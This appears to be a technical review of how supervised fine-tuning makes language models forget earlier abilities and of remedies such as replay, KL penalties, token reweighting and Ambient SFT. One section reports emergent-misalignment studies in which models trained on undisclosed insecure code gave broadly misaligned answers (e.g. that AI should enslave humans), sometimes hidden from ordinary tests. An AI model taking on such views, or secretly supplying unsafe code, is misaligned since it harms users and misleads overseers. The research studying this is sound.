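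*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that a range of open models were significantly worse calibrated after instruction tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found the same for models' stated confidence, whether or not the prompt used a chat format. SFT may not be the only cause, since *BaseCal* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback also causes overconfidence.

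Huang and colleagues study label smoothing as a remedy. It changes the objective by moving a small share of the target probability to other tokens, so extreme confidence no longer gives the lowest loss. Label smoothing helped preserve calibration, but it had little effect in some settings, which they link to the size of the model's layers and vocabulary.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt, as Jiang and colleagues' classification training did. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) analyse this problem in a simplified attention model in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*. They find that training all the attention weights can damage the ability. Training only the value matrix, which affects what information attention passes on but not how much weight it gives each token, improves answers to prompts without examples and preserves the ability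 to learn from examples. Adding examples to the training prompts mainly helped on the new task and made learning from examples worse on other tasks.

*New News* (2025) reports that as a model learned news items through fine-tuning, it sometimes became worse at answering questions when the prompt contained the same news. The router company should therefore check that its model still uses a product manual placed in the prompt, especially if it has also trained the model on that manual.

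### Broad misalignment from narrow data

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks in ways the developer didn't intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026; experiment first released in 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with target answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The trained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The set of questions was small and selected, so these rates don't estimate how often a user would see such answers.

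Forgetting is a poor explanation for why a model fine-tuned on insecure code became misaligned. A model trained in much the same way on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. If fine-tuning had caused misalignment by weakening the effects of earlier training, both of these models should have become misaligned too. A pretrained model with no alignment training to forget also became misaligned. This result is less certain, because the researchers had to put the questions inside a coding task, where insecure code and misaligned answers are hard to tell apart.

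The effect also differs from a loss of refusals, since models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the assistant's apparent intent in the data. An assistant that secretly gives users unsafe code seems malicious, while one that supplies it on request does not.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Alignment scores fell in all four after training on insecure code. The GPT models were fully fine-tuned and the Qwen models were trained with LoRA, so the effect doesn't depend on changing every weight.

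Other training data can also produce it, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Models give more misaligned answers to questions that resemble their training data, so the effect is easy to miss, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which found that common remedies can hide it from ordinary tests. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture that included insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt contained a code template.

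Researchers still disagree about why narrow training causes broad misalignment, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found none that fitted the narrow data equally well and clearly preserved broad alignment. They could also use the model's activations before the narrow training to predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes work in which researchers avoided the broad effect by adding a KL penalty, so a narrower solution seems to exist. Ordinary training may therefore favour the broader solution because nothing in the loss discourages it.

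It is less clear how easily the effect reverses. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from differences in answer length. When answer lengths were equal, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again, so neither state was permanent.

Most of these experiments train on answers written by language models. Betley and colleagues cite one study that trained on incorrect answers written by people. The resulting misalignment was also broad, but it often came with incoherent text. The router company's transcripts probably contain some honest mistakes, and the evidence doesn't yet show whether those would have the same effect as consistently harmful advice.

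## Trials of changes meant to preserve general capabilities

Developers can limit forgetting by changing fewer weights, as with LoRA and Deletion Tuning, by merging the old and new weights, or by training the model on its own outputs, as SDFT does. Other methods keep ordinary SFT but add old data to the training mix or alter the loss, and one uses the starting model to help answer each question. All these methods need more compute or add complexity, so they are worth using only if they do better than plain SFT with a well-chosen learning rate.

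### How much old text to replay

Replay mixes data from earlier training into fine-tuning. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how much replay is needed to limit forgetting. They pretrained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on 300,000 to 30 million tokens from each of 12 domains, such as scientific papers, emails and program code. Each fine-tuning sequence came from the pretraining data with a probability that they varied from 0 to 5%.

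They fitted this formula to the loss on pretraining text:

loss after = loss before + A Dᵝ / ((1 + Bp)N)ᵅ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting grows with the amount of new data and shrinks with model size. In the formula, replay has the same effect as multiplying the number of weights by 1 + Bp.

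For scientific papers from arXiv, B is 544 and α is 0.74, so 1% replay has the same predicted effect as multiplying the number of weights by 6.4, and it cuts the middle term to a quarter. For a model with 109 million weights trained on 9 million new tokens, the predicted rise in loss falls from 0.27 to 0.11. About half of what remains is the constant E, which replay doesn't reduce.

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% is enough to prevent forgetting, with almost no loss of performance on the new task. Their fitted constants imply that 1% divides the middle term by about 28 for a set of mathematics problems but only by about 2 for Wikipedia. The smaller reduction for Wikipedia matters less because Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text and causes less forgetting in the first place.

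Such a small share can be enough because a language model can usually distinguish an email from a scientific paper by the text so far, so making one behaviour more likely need not make the other less likely. If the replay theorem for mixtures applied directly, 1% replay would preserve only 1% of the old behaviour.

The 1% rule also applies only to the loss on pretraining text. Preserving skills from later training stages may require replaying data for those skills. When Thinking Machines trained an assistant on company documents, even mixing in 30% chat data did not fully preserve its ability to follow instructions. The router company starts from an instruction-tuned model, so it should replay varied instructions as well as web text.

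### Better results on the new task

Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can help a model learn the target data, even though it spends some of the training on old data. They gave models with 150 million weights 4 million tokens of target data, and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for plain fine-tuning. Depending on the domain, plain fine-tuning would have needed 1.09 to 1.87 times as much target data to match replay's loss on new target text.

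In their tests of larger models, replaying general instructions improved an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy at web navigation by up to 4.5%, and replaying general text improved another's accuracy on Basque questions by 2%. If a fraction ρ of the training steps uses old data, covering the same new data takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so 20% replay requires 25% more steps.

The likely reason is that replay reduces overfitting. Bethune and colleagues also found that when fine-tuning data were scarce, a small amount of replay could lower the loss on new text from the target domain, but too much raised it again.

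Developers who control pretraining can also mix some of the target data into it. The general text dilutes the target data, so the model can train on each example many times before it begins to memorise it. The model also starts fine-tuning closer to the target behaviour, so it should need smaller changes and forget less.

Kotha and Liang tested how early mixing affects performance on the target task. Their baseline used a single learning-rate schedule throughout training and put all the target data at the end. Replay improved data efficiency over this baseline by a factor of 1.53 to 2.06. Also moving some target data earlier raised the largest improvement to a factor of 4.80, but gave no further gain on code. When the model had already seen three quarters of the code data in the first stage, replay no longer helped.

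A small dataset can cause overfitting if the model sees it too often in pretraining. A company that downloads a finished model can't use this remedy, so Kotha and Liang ask developers to release a version from before the learning rate's final decay, which they expect to be a better starting point for fine-tuning. Their expectation fits the evidence that models become sharper, and forget more, once that decay begins.

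### Replaying text the model generates

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so Marek and colleagues have the starting model generate replay text before fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the beginning of a text, and it produced passages resembling pretraining data, including the opening of a medical paper, a history of Cinderella and some Python code.

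They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The total loss was

loss on new data + λ × loss on replay text

The second loss was either ordinary next-token prediction or KL(starting‖model). The replay text was either the model's own output or the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3.

The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of knowledge and science with both kinds of text. But next-token prediction on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay.

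Suppose, for example, that at some point in a web page, the starting model gives "router" a probability of 0.8 and "modem" 0.2, but the OLMo data use each word half the time. Before any fine-tuning, the average next-token gradient is already 0.3 for "router" and −0.3 for "modem", so the replay itself pulls the model away from its original predictions. The gradient of the KL penalty is the current probability minus the original one, which is zero for both words until the model begins to drift.

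If the model generates the replay text, "router" appears 80% of the time and the average next-token gradient is also zero. But each example still changes the weights. The gradient for "router" is −0.2 when the next word is "router" and 0.8 when it is "modem". These gradients cancel out only over many examples, so a small batch adds noise. The KL penalty avoids this noise by comparing the full set of probabilities.

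### Penalties on new-task data

Developers can also apply a KL penalty to the new training examples, which requires no replay text. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested this with LoRA on Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. They trained the models on each of five writing tasks separately, using 1,000 examples per task. The tasks were similar to those Luo and colleagues used. Their penalty was β × KL(model‖starting), the opposite direction to Marek and colleagues' penalty.

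Some runs also included web text as a substitute for pretraining data. The table gives averages over the four model sizes. General ability is the average score on six benchmarks, and the gain is the increase in a score that measures how closely the model's answers match the reference answers.

| Web texts per training example | KL strength β | Loss of general ability, points | Gain on the new task, points |
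|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |

The weakest penalty nearly halved the forgetting without reducing the gain, and adding web text reduced forgetting further. Stronger penalties prevented almost all the forgetting but also some of the learning. This is hard to avoid when the penalty applies to new-task examples, because it resists the same changes that the other part of the loss promotes, whereas a penalty on replay text resists only the side effects.

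Next-token prediction on substitute text helped here but did harm in the Verilog experiment. One possible reason is that plain fine-tuning did so much damage in these runs that a slight shift towards a different corpus mattered little by comparison. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text written by the models themselves, but it wasn't varied enough to make much difference, so the method of generating the text may matter.

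In full fine-tuning, applying a KL penalty to every example adds a third to a half to the computation, depending on how much computation the backward pass is assumed to take. The penalty also requires keeping a frozen copy of the starting model in memory, which LoRA already does. Adding one web text per training example roughly doubles the computation.

### Giving some tokens less weight

Another group of methods changes how much each target token counts in the loss. Lin and colleagues proposed TALR, which sets each token's weight according to how difficult the token is for the model. A simpler method, DFT, multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token.

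Diao and colleagues attribute forgetting to confident conflicts, where the model is confident of a token other than the target. Their method, entropy-adaptive fine-tuning (EAFT), reduces the loss in these cases by multiplying it by the entropy of the model's 20 most likely tokens, divided by ln 20. This weight is close to 0 when the model is confident of any token and 1 when all 20 are equally likely.

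Suppose the model gives "router" a probability of 0.99 and "gateway" 0.01, but the staff wrote "gateway". The entropy is 0.056, so the EAFT weight is 0.019. The table compares the length of the gradient on the logits in this case with its length at a position where 20 words, including the target, each have a probability of 0.05.

| Method | Confident of "router", target is "gateway" | Unsure among 20 words |
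|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 1.40 | 0.97 |
| DFT | 0.014 | 0.049 |
| EAFT | 0.026 | 0.97 |

DFT greatly reduces both gradients, while EAFT reduces only the one where the model was confident. With AdamW, these token weights mainly change which tokens determine the direction of the update.

Diao and colleagues trained three chat models on 19,000 mathematics solutions. The table shows the percentage-point changes in average score on three mathematics tests and three general tests.

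| Method | Qwen3-4B | GLM4-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | gain 1.1, loss 4.6 | gain 5.6, loss 6.0 | gain 22.7, loss 3.2 |
| KL penalty | gain 0.7, loss 1.5 | gain 2.2, loss 6.1 | gain 9.8, loss 3.9 |
| TALR | gain −3.9, loss 4.9 | gain 5.5, loss 5.1 | gain 15.7, loss 4.9 |
| EAFT | gain 1.0, loss 1.0 | gain 4.9, loss 3.9 | gain 21.7, loss 1.1 |

EAFT caused the least forgetting of the four methods in every model, and the models learned almost as much with it as with plain SFT. Two of the mathematics tests have 30 problems each, so one problem on either test changes the mathematics average of a single run by 1.1 points. Most of Qwen3-4B's loss in general capabilities came from one Chinese test of pronoun reference, on which plain SFT lowered the score by 10.7 points.

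Results were less favourable when the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to use software tools. EAFT kept 2.7 points more general ability than plain SFT but improved tool use by 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for plain SFT. EAFT adds almost no computation and doesn't need a second model.

EAFT rests on the assumption that the model's confident predictions are worth keeping, so it also slows the correction of outdated facts and confident mistakes, a weakness Diao and colleagues acknowledge. If the router company has renamed a product and the model confidently predicts the old name, EAFT will slow the model's learning of the new one.

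### The target behind each loss

These methods look different, but Xie and colleagues show that they all replace the single correct token with another target distribution. The gradient of the ordinary loss on the logits is the model's prediction p minus the target. For any other loss with gradient g, one can therefore work backwards to the target that would give the same update:

Q = p − g

Multiplying a token's loss by w, for example, gives the gradient w(p − δ), where δ puts all the probability on the observed token. The target is then

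Q = wδ + (1 − w)p

In the example with "router" and "gateway", plain SFT sets the target for "gateway" at 100%. EAFT sets it at 0.019 + 0.981 × 0.01, or about 2.9%.

However, that target rises as the model changes. Once "gateway" reaches 2.9%, the next target is higher, so reweighting slows the change, but with enough training "gateway" still ends up near 100%.

Adding λ × KL(starting‖model) to the loss does alter it, because the target then contains the starting model's fixed predictions:

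Q = (δ + λ × starting model) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the target for "gateway" stays at 50.5%. A KL penalty can therefore protect the old prediction however long training lasts, but it also prevents the model from fully learning the new one.

Xie and colleagues use this framework to design a method that relies on the observed token when the model finds it plausible and otherwise uses a teacher model's predictions. They report better results than other methods in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset they tested. The method needs a suitable teacher. Higher reasoning scores also don't show whether the model keeps its other abilities.

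### Matching softened predictions

Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, look for a penalty that leaves more room for learning. Their method, Ambient SFT, compares the current and starting models after softening the predictions of both. Softening raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. The loss is

−log p(y) + λ KL(starting at T‖model at T)

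At T = 1, the second term is an ordinary KL penalty. As T grows, all predictions become more alike, so the penalty shrinks toward zero and the objective approaches plain SFT.

Suppose the starting model gives "router" 0.7, "device" 0.2 and "gateway" 0.1, and training swaps the probabilities of "router" and "gateway". The penalty is 1.17 at T = 1 but only 0.20 at T = 2.5, the value the researchers mainly used. Softening also gives unlikely words more influence. If one of two words has a probability of 0.001, softening at T = 2.5 raises it to about 0.06. The penalty therefore allows more change among likely words while still discouraging changes to rare ones.

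In practice, a random quarter of the updates use only the matching term and the rest use only the SFT loss. This makes training take about 1.1 times as long.

Daras and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 21,000 instruction examples. The table compares the models' scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, with their average scores on seven tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning, calculated from the paper's results.

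| Model | IFEval: start | Plain SFT | Ambient SFT | Other tests: start | Plain SFT | Ambient SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 37.9 | 58.8 | 52.3 | 49.3 | 44.1 | 53.3 |
| 4B | 45.5 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| 8B | 56.2 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| 14B | 68.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 71.5 |

Ambient SFT prevented most or all of the average loss on the other tests, but the three smaller models learned less about following instructions. The training data came from 21 sources, and the starting model already predicted some of them much better than others. Choosing a temperature for each source raised the three models' IFEval scores to 58.2, 77.1 and 78.6, about the same as plain SFT or slightly better. It also kept most of the other benefits.

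An ordinary KL penalty did almost as well as Ambient SFT on the smallest model by the researchers' overall measure. The difference was clearer when they trained another model, OLMo-3-7B, to reason. Ambient SFT beat plain SFT on five of six tests, mostly by only a point or two, while the ordinary penalty did worse than plain SFT on all six. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights left the model scoring about as low as it had before training.

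The method works best when the starting model already encodes some knowledge of the new domain. In a separate experiment, the researchers adapted a model with 1.5 billion weights to five kinds of text. Ambient SFT lowered the loss on news from 2.01 to 1.68, while replay lowered it only to 1.99. On product reviews, neither did better than plain fine-tuning.

### Using both models to answer

A developer can also accept that the fine-tuned model has forgotten things and use the starting model alongside it. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the fine-tuned model answers first. The starting model then writes the final reply, using the question, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors.

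The researchers tested this on 19 pairs of models, eight for mathematics, eight for coding and three for estimating the nutrients in a meal. The table shows some of the average results.

| Measure | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, % correct | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Instruction following by mathematics models, % | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
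| Programming problems, % solved | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Error in nutrient estimates (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Nutrition answers in the user's language, % | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

Overall, the pairs kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and closed 94% of the gap in general abilities. They could also handle requests that neither model could manage alone. The nutrition models almost always replied in English because they had learned from English examples, but the starting model could give their estimates in the user's language. For the router company, this could mean accurate firmware advice in French.

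Giving a model a second attempt at the question doesn't explain the improvement. When the starting model received its own first answer, its nutrition error was 36.6, no better than before. When the fine-tuned model received its own answer, it used the right language only 1.3% of the time.

The method needs no training and works with models available only through an online service. It improved the nutrition estimates of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a commercial model, and the two models together did better than either alone. But every question requires an answer from both models for as long as the product is in use.

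It also depends on how well the starting model can use the first answer. On mathematics questions with formatting rules, the 7-billion-weight starting model often returned only the final answer and ignored the rules. Pairs built on it scored an average of 7.5 points below their starting model, compared with 1.8 points for pairs built on a 32-billion-weight model.

### Compared with a lower learning rate

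Marek and colleagues provide the best evidence that a remedy can reduce forgetting beyond what a low learning rate achieves alone. They fine-tuned a model with 205 million weights on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, using a learning rate of 0.00001 to limit forgetting. Plain fine-tuning still raised the loss on general text, and adding a KL penalty on replay text led to the least forgetting. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

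They also tried a range of learning rates on models with 6 million weights. Lower rates reduced forgetting both with and without replay, so the two methods work together. Replay also let the models train at a high rate without much forgetting and reach the same loss on the new data sooner. It can therefore reduce total computation, although each update requires more. Replay can't help much when pretraining has already used up a model's capacity. The Verilog experiment, the only one with a larger model, compared kinds of replay but not learning rates.

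Kotha and Liang tuned the learning rate for plain fine-tuning, but they measured performance on the new task, not retention. Daras and colleagues varied the number of epochs. With plain SFT, going from two to six epochs raised IFEval from 71.0 to 80.8 but lowered all seven other scores, including mathematics from 37.3 to 30.0. With Ambient SFT, the same increase raised IFEval from 63.8 to 73.4, and the other scores changed by no more than about two points. However, its six-epoch IFEval score was only slightly higher than plain SFT's score after two.

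Several remedies have not been compared with plain fine-tuning at gentler settings. Diao and colleagues trained with every method for ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and Riemer and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA. Joshi and colleagues removed at least 81% of the forgetting in several experiments just by choosing gentler settings, so EAFT's advantage of two to four points over plain SFT could shrink or disappear if plain SFT were tuned the same way. In *SFT-as-Context*, 16 of the 19 fine-tuned models were public releases, and nobody knows how much a gentler version of each would have forgotten.

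Teaching models new facts would be a more demanding test. When Prashant and colleagues taught models about fictional authors, a low learning rate prevented most of the forgetting but also about half of the learning. A KL penalty on replay text seems the most promising remedy to try, because it preserves the model's predictions on old text without directly penalizing the model for learning the new facts.
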